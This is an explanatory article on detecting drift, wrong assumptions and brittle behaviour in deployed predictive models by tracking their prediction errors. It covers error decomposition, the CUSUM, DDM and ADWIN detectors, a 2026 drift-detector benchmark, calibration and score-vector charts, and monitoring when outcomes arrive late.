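# Using prediction errors to detect drift, wrong assumptions and brittle models

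## What a model's errors can and cannot show

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted to past records, that uses facts about a case to predict something not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature, the price a house will sell for, or whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. Once the model is in use, the actual outcomes gradually become known. The most direct way to check whether the model still works is to compare its predictions with those outcomes and track the errors over months or years. Economists, weather forecasters, engineers and machine-learning researchers all do this, but they use different terms for it.

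A model's errors can rise because the world changed, because the model rested on a bad assumption all along, or because someone broke a database. Its average error can also stay level while the model gets much worse for a fifth of the people it serves.

### Error, residual and noise

Prediction error is the gap between what a model predicted and what happened. For a yes/no prediction, an error is a wrong answer, such as a spam filter letting a junk message through. For a numerical prediction, the residual is the outcome minus the prediction, so it gives both the size and direction of the error. If the forecast was 20 degrees and the thermometer read 23, the residual is +3.

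Irreducible noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible model given the same inputs. For example, nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) gives an extreme case, a series that varies around zero and is uncorrelated with its past values. The best linear forecast is always zero. A chart of these forecasts against outcomes looks hopeless, but no other linear forecast does better.

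A large error shows that a model is poor only if the best possible model would have a smaller one. To measure how close a model comes to the best one, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) divides the reduction in error that the model achieves by the largest reduction possible. If blind guessing errs 50% of the time, the model 20% and the best possible model 10%, the model has achieved 30 of the 40 possible percentage points, or 75%.

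In practice nobody knows how much of a model's error is irreducible, and *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that this limit cannot be measured. The limit also depends on the inputs. In an example from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), two classes overlap when a model has one measurement of each case and separate cleanly once it has a second. Error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, so a team that attributes its remaining errors to noise is making a claim about the inputs it chose to collect.

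Diebold and Lopez show that the errors of an optimal forecast average zero and could not have been predicted from the information available when the forecast was made. One common violation is autocorrelation, where one period's error helps predict the next. If a shop's sales forecast is likelier to run too high this week because it ran too high last week, the forecaster has failed to use available information. Forecasts made several steps ahead are an exception, because their errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are optimal. For example, a forecast made on Monday for Thursday and one made on Tuesday for Friday will both miss a storm that forms on Wednesday. Diebold and Lopez add that an analyst can show that errors were predictable from a particular piece of information but can never check every piece, so a finding that errors were unpredictable is always provisional.

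A single outcome shows very little about a predicted probability. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and judging it takes many cases. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, gives the example of patients with a predicted 10% risk of death, for whom a model is well calibrated if about 10 in every 100 die. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients by risk. Doubling every figure in a list of low risks keeps the order the same, but decisions that depend on the actual level of risk may then be wrong.

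Interpreting a model's current errors requires a reference period, a stretch of past performance to compare them with. Suppose a model got 8% of cases wrong in its first three months in service. If its true error rate is still 8%, the number of errors in a batch of 100 predictions will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. A batch with 11 errors is therefore unremarkable, but 1,100 errors in 10,000 predictions is too many to attribute to chance.

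### Input shift and concept drift

Input shift is a change in the mix of cases the model sees, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days and then used in rain and snow, where what counts as a car has not changed. Concept drift is a change in the relation itself, so that the same input now calls for a different prediction, as when a patient builds up resistance to a drug and the same dose no longer has the same effect. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the data, and calls input shift "virtual" and a changed relation "real".

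Neither data shift nor concept drift has a fixed effect on error. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tests a tumour classifier at two new sites. The images at both differed greatly from those at the original site, but performance dropped substantially at only one. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that concept drift can occur without changing the error rate. This happens if the drift turns some wrong answers into right ones and an equal number of right answers into wrong ones.

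Whether a shift in the inputs alone can make a new model necessary also depends on the type of model. According to *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), it can for linear regression, but not for decision trees, which can fit each region of the inputs separately. If the true relation is a curve, the best straight line through it depends on which part of the curve the cases come from, so the old line fits badly once the cases move to another part.

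Change also comes at different speeds. In abrupt drift a new state replaces the old one at once, while in gradual drift the two coexist and the new one takes a growing share of cases. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) illustrates both with a news reader called Kate, who suddenly wants stories about meat prices in New Zealand because she has an article to write, and gradually reads more property news as she becomes keener to buy a flat. The start of a gradual change is hard to detect because Kate's first few property stories look like random noise. Other changes move slowly through intermediate stages, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of payment fraudsters who move from stolen credit cards to virtual cards and bots.

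A drift detector is software that monitors a stream of errors or inputs and raises an alarm when the stream departs far enough from its past. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing relevant has changed. Detection delay is the time, or the number of predictions, between a change and the alarm. If customers change their habits on 1 March and the alarm comes on 20 March, the delay is 19 days. Cerqueira and colleagues describe the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. A rule that waits for more data should be more accurate but will raise the alarm later, and different rules balance accuracy and delay differently.

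### Three readings of a bad run

Suppose a model's errors have grown, or show a pattern they should not have.

If the world changed, the model's errors should be acceptable up to some date and worse after it, and the same inputs should lead to different outcomes before and after. A new model fitted to recent cases should beat the old one. A known event around that date, such as a new tax or a competitor's price cut, would support this explanation.

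If an assumption was wrong from the start, the errors from the reference period already contain traces of it, and an analyst can find them without new data. The OTexts forecasting textbook page *7.3 Evaluating the regression model* recommends plotting the residuals against every input in the model and also against inputs left out of it. A pattern against an included input suggests that the model has a straight relation where the real one is curved, and a pattern against an omitted input suggests that the input belongs in the model. Such a fault can do little harm for years, because a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well enough. Errors then rise when the inputs shift beyond that stretch, so the date on which they first rose is weak evidence that the world changed on that date.

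An error may also mean that the model relied on a cue that failed, which researchers call a shortcut. Barboza and colleagues describe an image classifier for cows that has come to depend on green pasture and fails on a cow at the beach. OTexts gives a simpler example, a model that predicts Australian air passenger numbers from rice production in Guinea. Both rose over the same years, so rice production "explains" about 96% of the variation in passenger numbers. Short-term forecasts from such a model may look reasonable, but they will generally not keep working. Its residuals are strongly autocorrelated, a warning that is visible before any forecast fails. Testing for a failed cue requires finding or making cases where the cue appears without the outcome, or the outcome without the cue, such as pastures with no cows and cows on sand. If errors are high in those cases and low elsewhere, reliance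 on the cue is the likely cause, and more training pictures from the same pasture will not help.

These readings can overlap. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, with education deliberately left out. When the model was applied in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling, accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Given only the inputs the model had, the relation between demographics and employment differed between the two states, which is concept drift by definition. But adding education and refitting the model, still on West Virginia data, raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The original drop can be described as a change in the world or as a wrong assumption about which inputs mattered. The second description is more useful because it suggests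 how to fix the model.

Observational records cannot always show whether a treatment's effect has changed. Barboza and colleagues imagine a treatment that goes mostly to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If severity changes over time and nobody records it, the association between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment's effect has not. A controlled experiment or a record of severity could establish that the effect held steady, but the existing observational records alone cannot.

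Errors can also come from faulty records, which are worth checking for before choosing among the three readings. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If users lose interest, their recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. Recorded activity also falls if a faulty join between two database tables fills in zeros for active users, but those users are no more likely to cancel than before. The resulting errors look like concept drift because a recorded zero no longer means what it used to, and the fix is to repair the join.

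*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of model monitoring, gives a similar example in which page visits by younger users suddenly drop on a shopping site. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the right response is to wait. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or an unnoticed change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case an engineer needs to fix it. The alert is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires campaign dates, error logs and market news.

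### Splitting a change in average error

Most monitoring starts from an average error rate, which can change for two different reasons. A model might serve two groups. Group A makes up 80% of cases, and the model gets 5% of them wrong. Group B makes up the other 20%, and the model gets 20% of them wrong. The average error rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

| Situation | Share of A | Error in A | Share of B | Error in B | Average error |
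|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 80% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| New mix only | 50% | 5% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| New errors only | 80% | 2% | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| Both | 50% | 2% | 50% | 32% | 17% |

If a model's error is 5% in group A and 20% in group B, and four cases in five come from A, its average error is 8%. If the mix shifts to half and half, the average rises to 12.5% although the model is as good for each group as before. If the mix stays the same but the error falls to 2% in A and rises to 32% in B, the average stays at 8%, and anyone who watches only the average will miss a serious decline for one case in five.

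The change in the average splits into two sums:

change = Σ (new share − old share) × old error + Σ new share × (new error − old error)

Σ means the sum over the groups. The first sum is the part due to the new mix, and the second is the part due to changed error within groups. If only the mix changes, the first sum is (−0.3 × 5) + (0.3 × 20) = 4.5 points and the second is zero. If only the errors within groups change, the first sum is zero and the second is (0.8 × −3) + (0.2 × 12) = 0, so the second group's increased error is visible only in the separate terms.

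*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula with individual cases in place of groups, and looks for hidden declines in real data. A model that predicts public health insurance lost 13.7% of its accuracy on average when moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, but 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. A model that predicts hospital readmission lost 6.1% on average when moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves mainly poorer patients, but 15.4% in one large subgroup. Part of that decline arose because the two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency visits differently. After the researchers corrected this, the change in case mix no longer produced a significant drop in any subgroup.

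The split between mix and errors depends on how it is calculated. In the bottom row of the table, the average rises by 9 points, and the formula assigns 4.5 to the mix and 4.5 to the errors. But one could equally measure the errors at the old shares and the mix at the new errors, which would assign all 9 points to the mix. The split can also mislead when groups are too coarse, because a change in the mix of cases inside group B will look like a change in the model's performance on B.

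Cai and colleagues reduce the first difficulty by comparing the old and new relations only on the kinds of case common to both periods, and by counting separately the error from cases rare or absent in training. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. When they trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, it was 66% accurate on the general population, and a new model trained after collecting data on older people reached 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. Where old and new cases do not overlap, this comparison is impossible, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is then ill-defined.

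### What to ask of any record of errors

The first question is whether anyone observes the outcome. Some outcomes never become known, and a prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a warning leads a doctor to intervene in time.

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome, if it arrives at all. In typical cases described by Leest and colleagues (2026), a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a customer's report, and a loan default shows up months after the decision to lend. If the delay is six months, an error rate calculated today measures how the model performed six months ago.

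Prediction errors can be measured only for cases whose outcomes are known. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, so it cannot measure its errors on the people it turned away.

Whether a model's errors seem to have changed depends on the reference period they are compared with. If that period already contains the fault, a bad model will look steady. Errors from a quiet summer are also a poor baseline for errors in December.

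Retraining a model, fixing a database and collecting data on a neglected group are usually jobs for different people, so it also matters who learns what caused the errors. An alarm about a broken join does little good if it reaches only the person in charge of retraining, who may well train the next model on the zeros the join produced.

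## Error-rate drift detectors tested on seven data streams

An error-based drift detector needs the outcome of each prediction, preferably soon afterwards. It records each wrong prediction as 1 and each right one as 0. The hard part is telling a chance run of errors from a lasting rise in the error rate.

### How the main detectors work

The oldest method still in wide use is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It came out of industrial quality control. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give its usual form:

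Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K), with an alarm when Uᵢ > H

Xᵢ is 1 if prediction i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and μ₀ is the error rate in the reference period. K is an allowance set at half the smallest rise in error rate worth detecting, and H is the threshold that triggers the alarm.

Suppose a model normally gets 10% of its predictions wrong and its owner wants to detect a rise to 20%. K is then 0.05, so each error adds 0.85 to the sum and each correct prediction subtracts 0.15. At a 10% error rate, the sum falls by an average of 0.05 per prediction and keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.05 per prediction, so the alarm comes about 100 predictions after the change if H is 5 and about 200 if H is 10. The delay grows in proportion to H, but the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, so a slightly longer wait prevents most false alarms.

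Machine-learning researchers usually call their version of CUSUM the Page-Hinkley test. It keeps a running total of Xᵢ − μ₀ − K and raises an alarm when the total rises more than H above its lowest point so far. Franck and colleagues note that this is mathematically the same as CUSUM. In practice, though, quality engineers fix μ₀ at a target or at the average of a reference period, whereas drift-detection researchers mostly use the average of everything observed so far, including data from after the change.

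That choice can prevent an alarm. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 10% error, then a long run at 20%. The running average rises slowly and reaches 15% after 1,000 further predictions, when the sum stops growing. If the errors arrive evenly, the sum peaks at about 19. With H at 20, the test with the running average would never raise the alarm, while a test with μ₀ fixed at 10% would raise it after about 400 predictions at the higher rate.

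The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which João Gama and three colleagues published in 2004, treats errors like tosses of a biased coin. After i predictions it computes the share wrong so far, pᵢ, and the standard deviation of that share:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. When pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2·s_min, it issues a warning and starts saving new cases. When pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 3·s_min, it raises the alarm, the software trains a new model on the saved cases, and the counts restart from zero.

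Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions with 10% error. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so the alarm line is about 12.8%. The error rate then jumps to 20%. After 240 more predictions, the model has made 148 errors in 1,240, an overall error rate of 11.94%. Adding the current standard deviation of 0.92 points gives 12.86%, just over the alarm line.

If the same jump comes after 10,000 good predictions, the alarm takes about 640 predictions. The alarm line is lower, at 10.9%, but this is outweighed because each new error changes the overall error share much less. DDM is therefore slower to raise an alarm for a model with a long good record than for a new one. A variant called EDDM measures the distance between successive errors instead of their share. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, EDDM suits gradual change better but is more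 prone to false alarms when the data are noisy.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids the dilution. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of past errors and tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two parts have average error rates that differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the older part and reports a change. The version in common use sets the threshold at

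ε = √((2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′)

where σ² is the variance of the errors in the window, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ for parts of length n₀ and n₁. The user chooses δ, which governs how readily the detector raises false alarms, and δ′ is δ divided by the logarithm of the window's length. When the older part is long, m is nearly equal to the length of the newer part. The threshold then depends almost entirely on how many new results there are.

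| Predictions before the jump from 10% to 20% | DDM's alarm line | Delay with DDM | Delay with ADWIN (δ = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.8% | about 240 | about 450 |
| 10,000 | 10.9% | about 640 | about 290 |
| 100,000 | 10.3% | about 1,900 | about 280 |

These delays assume that errors arrive evenly, and delays in real streams would vary around these values. ADWIN is the slower of the two when the record is short, because it requires stronger evidence, but it is much faster when the record is long, because a longer record only makes the old error rate more certain. ADWIN drops the old part of the record after the alarm, so it can compare the next change with the 20% period alone instead of with a blend of 10% and 20%.

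Cutting a window in two works best when the change is sudden. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift a detector reports depends partly on where it cuts. In their example, the mean of a series climbs in small steps from 0 to 10. A cut in the middle gives two averages only about 5 apart. A cut near either end describes that end well but averages together the different levels in the rest.

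### The 2026 benchmark

Real data seldom come with the date on which something changed, so nobody can say for certain whether an alarm was right. Cerqueira and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026, got round this by planting changes in real data. They took seven datasets of between 8,563 and 100,000 records, covering road surfaces, forest cover, electricity prices, gas sensors, weather, body posture and buildings beside the Rialto bridge in Venice. They shuffled each one to break up any drift it already contained. Then they picked a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through and altered everything after it in one of four ways:

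- Filtering drops every record in which one chosen input exceeds its earlier median. The relation of input to outcome stays the same, so this is a pure input shift.
- Permutation rearranges the input columns, as if someone had reordered a table without telling the model's owner.
- A rarer class results from dropping some of the records with one particular outcome.
- Relabelling gives every record of one class the label of another and leaves the inputs alone. This is concept drift in its plainest form.

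Each change had an abrupt form and a gradual one, in which the share of altered records rose steadily over 500 to 2,500 records. Cerqueira and colleagues ran 50 trials for each dataset and kind of change. The model was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as records arrive, and it kept learning from each outcome throughout. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the change and a cutoff 500 to 2,500 records after the change was complete, depending on the dataset. To avoid tuning a detector on the data used to judge it, they chose each detector's settings on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

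They scored the detectors by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of changes that the detector caught. A detector needs high precision and high recall to score well. The table gives each detector's average rank among the 14, where 1 is best. Each cell lists the result for abrupt drift first, then gradual drift.

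| Detector | Filtering | Permutation | Rarer class | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 / 5.9 | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 1.9 |
| STEPD | 3.4 / 5.4 | 3.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 5.2 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| ABCD | 8.1 / 11.7 | 3.9 / 4.1 | 8.0 / 9.8 | 3.6 / 5.1 |
| ADWIN | 4.1 / 6.0 | 7.6 / 11.2 | 4.1 / 6.8 | 7.1 / 7.9 |
| HDDMW | 7.1 / 5.5 | 6.9 / 6.3 | 5.8 / 5.2 | 6.0 / 5.4 |
| HDDMA | 7.4 / 9.7 | 5.6 / 7.9 | 6.3 / 7.8 | 5.4 / 10.5 |
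| GMA | 9.0 / 3.9 | 7.7 / 6.6 | 8.7 / 6.1 | 7.3 / 4.7 |
| RDDM | 6.6 / 4.7 | 10.2 / 6.4 | 7.9 / 6.6 | 9.1 / 5.3 |
| DDM | 7.3 / 6.1 | 11.4 / 9.4 | 6.0 / 4.7 | 9.9 / 8.1 |
| CUSUM | 5.6 / 6.3 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 6.1 / 7.3 | 9.2 / 9.7 |
| EWMA | 9.7 / 11.7 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 9.4 / 10.6 | 10.9 / 12.0 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13.1 / 10.9 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 11.6 / 9.7 | 10.1 / 11.1 |
| STUDD (indirect) | 6.4 / 4.2 | 6.8 / 7.6 | 9.9 / 7.1 | 9.6 / 8.1 |
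| ABCD(X) (inputs only) | 12.7 / 13.0 | 1.0 / 3.3 | 13.1 / 13.0 | 13.1 / 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD did best overall. STEPD compares the model's accuracy over a short recent window with its accuracy before that. SEED works much like ADWIN but groups the errors into blocks and merges neighbouring blocks that look alike, so it has fewer cuts to test. Both keep recent errors separate from old ones, which fits the arithmetic above, although ADWIN does the same and ranked only in the middle on permutation and relabelling. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute much of STEPD's strength to tuning, while SEED was the only detector whose median score did not improve with tuning. SEED is therefore the better starting point for someone with no labelled changes to tune on.

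The absolute scores were poor, which the ranks do not show. On abrupt relabelling, SEED's average F1 was 0.37 and DDM's was 0.09. On gradual relabelling, SEED had a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.23, so more than three in four of its alarms were false. GMA, which ranked first on gradual filtering, caught every gradual change of every kind, but only 7% to 8% of its alarms were correct. It raised alarms all the time and could rank first only because the other detectors did so badly on gradual filtering. Part of the reason must be that filtering need not raise the model's error. When the error doesn't rise, an error-based detector has nothing to detect, but the benchmark still counts the lack of an alarm as a miss.

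ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, is the clearest case of a detector suited to one kind of change. It scored an F1 of 0.98 on abrupt permutation but zero on relabelling, which it cannot detect because relabelling leaves the inputs unchanged. Its zero on the rarer class is less obvious, since removing records of one class usually changes the mix of inputs. It also scored only 0.02 on abrupt filtering, which changes only the inputs, so even a change in the inputs can be too subtle for it to detect. STUDD, which trains a second model to imitate the first and monitors how well the imitation holds up, did better on filtering but was also weak on abrupt changes to the labels.

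Most detectors, including SEED and STEPD, did worse on gradual change. RDDM, a version of DDM that discards old results during long stable periods, outranked DDM in six of the eight comparisons, as expected from the dilution argument. But on gradual changes RDDM had the same problem as GMA, with recall near 1 and precision of 7% to 8%.

Shuffling limits how far the benchmark's results carry over to a model in service, because it removes seasons, trends and autocorrelation. Detectors such as DDM rely on errors being independent. If each error had a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halved with every further step, the variance of the average error would triple. DDM's threshold of three standard deviations would then be only about 1.7 true standard deviations, and false alarms would become much more common. The benchmark contains no streams with correlated errors, so its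 false alarm rates may well be lower than those on real streams.

The benchmark also supplies every outcome immediately, which few businesses can do. Each run contains one change, and none contains slow drift with no clear before and after. The Hoeffding tree starts learning the new relation at once, so its errors subside, whereas a model that nobody updates would keep making errors and give a detector more evidence of the change.

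Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the relabelling test on the Electricity data with five classifiers and found the ranking of detectors largely unchanged. The exception was Page-Hinkley, which depended heavily on the choice of model. Its F1 was 0.06 or less with four of the classifiers and 0.78 with OzaBoost, which put it level with STEPD.

### Why earlier comparisons misled

Before 2026, most researchers tested a drift detector by retraining a classifier at every alarm, and they took higher accuracy as proof that the alarms were good. They often used the Electricity dataset, which has 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales between May 1996 and December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price will go up or down.

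Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, counted more than 40 experiments that had used the benchmark and tested a rule that uses no model and predicts that the price will move in the same direction as last time. Prices fall in 58% of the records, so if the records were independent, the rule would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). It was right 85% of the time because the price rises or falls for long stretches.

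This makes the dataset a poor test of drift detectors. Žliobaitė imagined a detector that raises alarms at random, attached to a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm. With no alarms, the classifier always predicts a fall and scores 58%. With an alarm after every record, it repeats the last label and scores 85.3%. Between these extremes, accuracy rises with the number of random alarms. Žliobaitė also collected 17 published results on the dataset, and 11 were less accurate than repeating the last label.

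*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reported that adding drift detection significantly improved accuracy on this dataset, but acknowledged that its simple model ignored possible autocorrelation. Given Žliobaitė's result, such a gain is weak evidence that the alarms marked real changes.

Bifet, one of ADWIN's two inventors, generalised this point in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). When data depend on their own recent past, a method that detects no change can still raise a classifier's accuracy, so Bifet proposed that researchers stop using classifiers alone to evaluate detectors. According to Komorniczak's summary of the experiments in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), rebuilding the classifier after a fixed number of records beat every detector Bifet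 tried.

Gower-Winter and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on 11 real or partly real streams. On Electricity, a simple classifier called Naive Bayes scored 76.3% without resets, 82.4% with DDM and 82.3% with ADWIN. Repeating the last label scored 84.8%, and resetting the classifier every 60 records, with no detector, scored 86.3%. Regular resetting did worse than the detectors on a stream of insect data with abrupt changes, scoring 54.2%, against 61.2% with DDM and 63.2% with ADWIN. Repeating the last label scores only 25% on that stream, so the labels do not come in long runs and frequent resetting is less useful.

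Gower-Winter and colleagues retrained a random forest at regular intervals on all the data so far, and across the 11 streams it did about as well as the best methods built for drift. If outcomes arrive quickly and retraining takes little compute, retraining on a schedule may keep a model as accurate as using a drift detector would, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

Komorniczak tested accuracy as a measure of drift detection on artificial streams, where the dates of all changes are known. Random alarms took the place of a detector, and each alarm triggered a rebuild of the classifier. High accuracy went with fewer missed changes, but also with more false alarms and with alarms further from any real change. On streams from two of the seven generators, the changes barely affected accuracy, so accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the alarms. Cerqueira and colleagues avoid this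 problem by scoring alarms against known dates and by shuffling the Electricity records, though the shuffling also removes the long stretches that make this dataset hard in practice.

### Drift that leaves the error rate unchanged

All the error-based detectors described so far miss drift that leaves the average error rate unchanged. Suppose a company predicts which customers will renew a subscription, and the customers fall into two equal groups. The model gives group A an 80% chance of renewing and group B a 20% chance, so it predicts that everyone in A will renew and no one in B will. It is wrong for about 20% of each group. Then the company cuts its price, and renewals rise to 90% in A and 30% in B. The model is now wrong for about 10% of A and 30% of B, which is still 20% overall. CUSUM, DDM and ADWIN would find no change in the average, although every probability the model gives is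 now 10 points too low.

Franck and colleagues built a chart for this situation. It watches calibration, so it needs the model's probabilities and the outcomes but no access to the model's workings. For each outcome the chart compares two explanations, one in which the stated probabilities are right and one in which they are off by a specified amount. Suppose the user wants to know if the true odds of an event have become δ times the stated odds. For a stated probability p, the chart adds

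ln(δ/(δp + 1 − p)) if the event happens, and ln(1/(δp + 1 − p)) if it does not,

and, as in CUSUM, the sum never drops below zero.

In the subscription example, the odds of renewal have roughly doubled in both groups, so δ = 2 is a good choice. In group A, where the model expected renewals, a renewal adds 0.11 to the sum and a cancellation subtracts 0.59. In group B, a renewal adds 0.51 and a cancellation subtracts 0.18. Before the price cut, the sum falls by about 0.04 per customer on average. Afterwards it rises by about 0.03, so it will eventually cross any alarm threshold.

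A second parameter, γ, measures whether probabilities are too extreme or too moderate. Franck and colleagues set the alarm threshold by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm stays the same at every step. With that chance set to 1 in 200, well-calibrated predictions triggered a false alarm after 205 to 234 steps on average, close to the intended 200. When they doubled or halved the odds or the spread, the alarm came after 28 to 43 steps on average with one outcome per step.

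They also tried the chart on an image classifier that separates vehicles from animals. They trained it without any pictures of birds or planes and then adjusted its probabilities until they were well calibrated. The chart raised no alarm for 3,500 predictions. Then birds and planes began to make up half of the pictures, and the chart raised an alarm 32 predictions after this change. The test was favourable because the new kinds of picture appeared suddenly and in large numbers. The user must also guess which kind of miscalibration will occur. Of four charts, each set for a different kind, two raised an alarm.

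Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, monitor score vectors instead of error rates. Most models have parameters, numbers that fitting adjusts until the training data are as probable as possible. For each new case, the score vector lists how strongly, and in which direction, that case would push each parameter. Over the training data the pushes cancel out exactly, because otherwise fitting would have continued. If the relation between input and outcome later changes, they stop cancelling.

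For a logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes, the push on each parameter is the outcome minus the predicted probability, multiplied by that parameter's input. In the subscription example, the baseline parameter has an input of 1 for everyone, so its average push goes from zero to +0.1. If a second parameter has an input of +1 in group A and −1 in group B, its pushes still average zero. The chart therefore raises an alarm and indicates that the general level has moved but the contrast between the groups has not. Zhang and colleagues add that updating the model after such a change can make it more accurate. Here, updating would leave every yes/no prediction the same but correct the probabilities, which matter if the company uses them to set the size of a discount.

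Single score vectors are very noisy, so Zhang and colleagues smooth them:

z_t = λ·s_t + (1 − λ)·z_{t−1}

where s_t is the score vector of case t and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old cases fade. They then measure how far z_t lies from its normal average, taking into account how much each component usually varies, and raise an alarm if that distance is too large. They also recommend running the chart over the training data before the model goes into service. If it signals there, the reference period already contains a change, and the analyst can discard the older part or look for a missing input.

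Setting the alarm limit takes a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues hold back part of the training data and set the limit from the distances in it. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2026) show that with only 2,000 training cases and a target of one false signal per 1,000 time points, the older method gave more than 60. Their replacement refits the model many times on resampled data to estimate how much the distance varies by chance, and its false-signal rate stayed close to the target. In one run, they replaced a straight-line relation at observation 201 with an even mixture of that line and a slightly flatter one, and the alarm came at observation 258. The target applies to each time point separately, so a chart that runs for many thousands of predictions will still give some false signals. A guarantee for the whole run needs a different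 kind of test.

The score chart works with fewer kinds of model than the calibration chart. It does not apply directly to random forests and similar models, which have no smoothly adjustable parameters. For a neural network with millions of parameters, Zhang and colleagues suggest watching only a subset. An alarm also does not always mean concept drift, because a shift in the inputs can unbalance the pushes too if the model was a straight line fitted to a curve.

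## Monitoring when true outcomes come late or never

An error-based detector has to wait for true outcomes, which take a long time to arrive in lending and fraud detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at days or weeks in card fraud, months to years in insurance claims, and sometimes years in clinical prediction.

Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model. With a 120-day wait, if fraudsters change their methods on 1 March, the outcomes for that day are complete on 29 June. A detector that then needs 20 more days of outcomes raises its alarm on 19 July. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured this effect on artificial data. A monitor that detected a change after 1,300 records without delay took 2,300 when outcomes came 1,000 records late and 3,300 when they came 2,000 records late.

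The outcomes that arrive early are a biased sample. Suppose a model flags 100 of 10,000 payments, and investigators confirm within a day that 60 of them were fraud. The bank then knows that the other 40 were false alarms, but it learns about fraud among the 9,900 unflagged payments only when customers complain. If the model misses a new kind of fraud entirely, the early figures don't change.

### A test for harmful change

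Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that can use outcomes arriving late, in batches or for only some of the cases. It works in three steps:

1. Before the model goes into service, measure its error on labelled cases and compute an upper confidence bound, a value that the true error is very unlikely to exceed.
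2. As outcomes arrive, compute a lower confidence bound on the model's error in service.
3. Raise an alarm when the new lower bound exceeds the old upper bound plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

The tolerance makes this a test for harmful change. The test should not raise an alarm if a shift in the inputs leaves the error roughly unchanged.

Podkopaev and Ramdas set the tolerance at 5 percentage points in their simulations, where 1,000 labelled cases put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a measured error of 10%, the alarm would sound once the lower bound on the error in service passed 17.5%. If that lower bound lies three standard deviations below the observed error, the alarm takes about 2,300 outcomes when the model's error in service is 20%, and about 120 when it is 30%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows more generally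 that, in a later version of the method, the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

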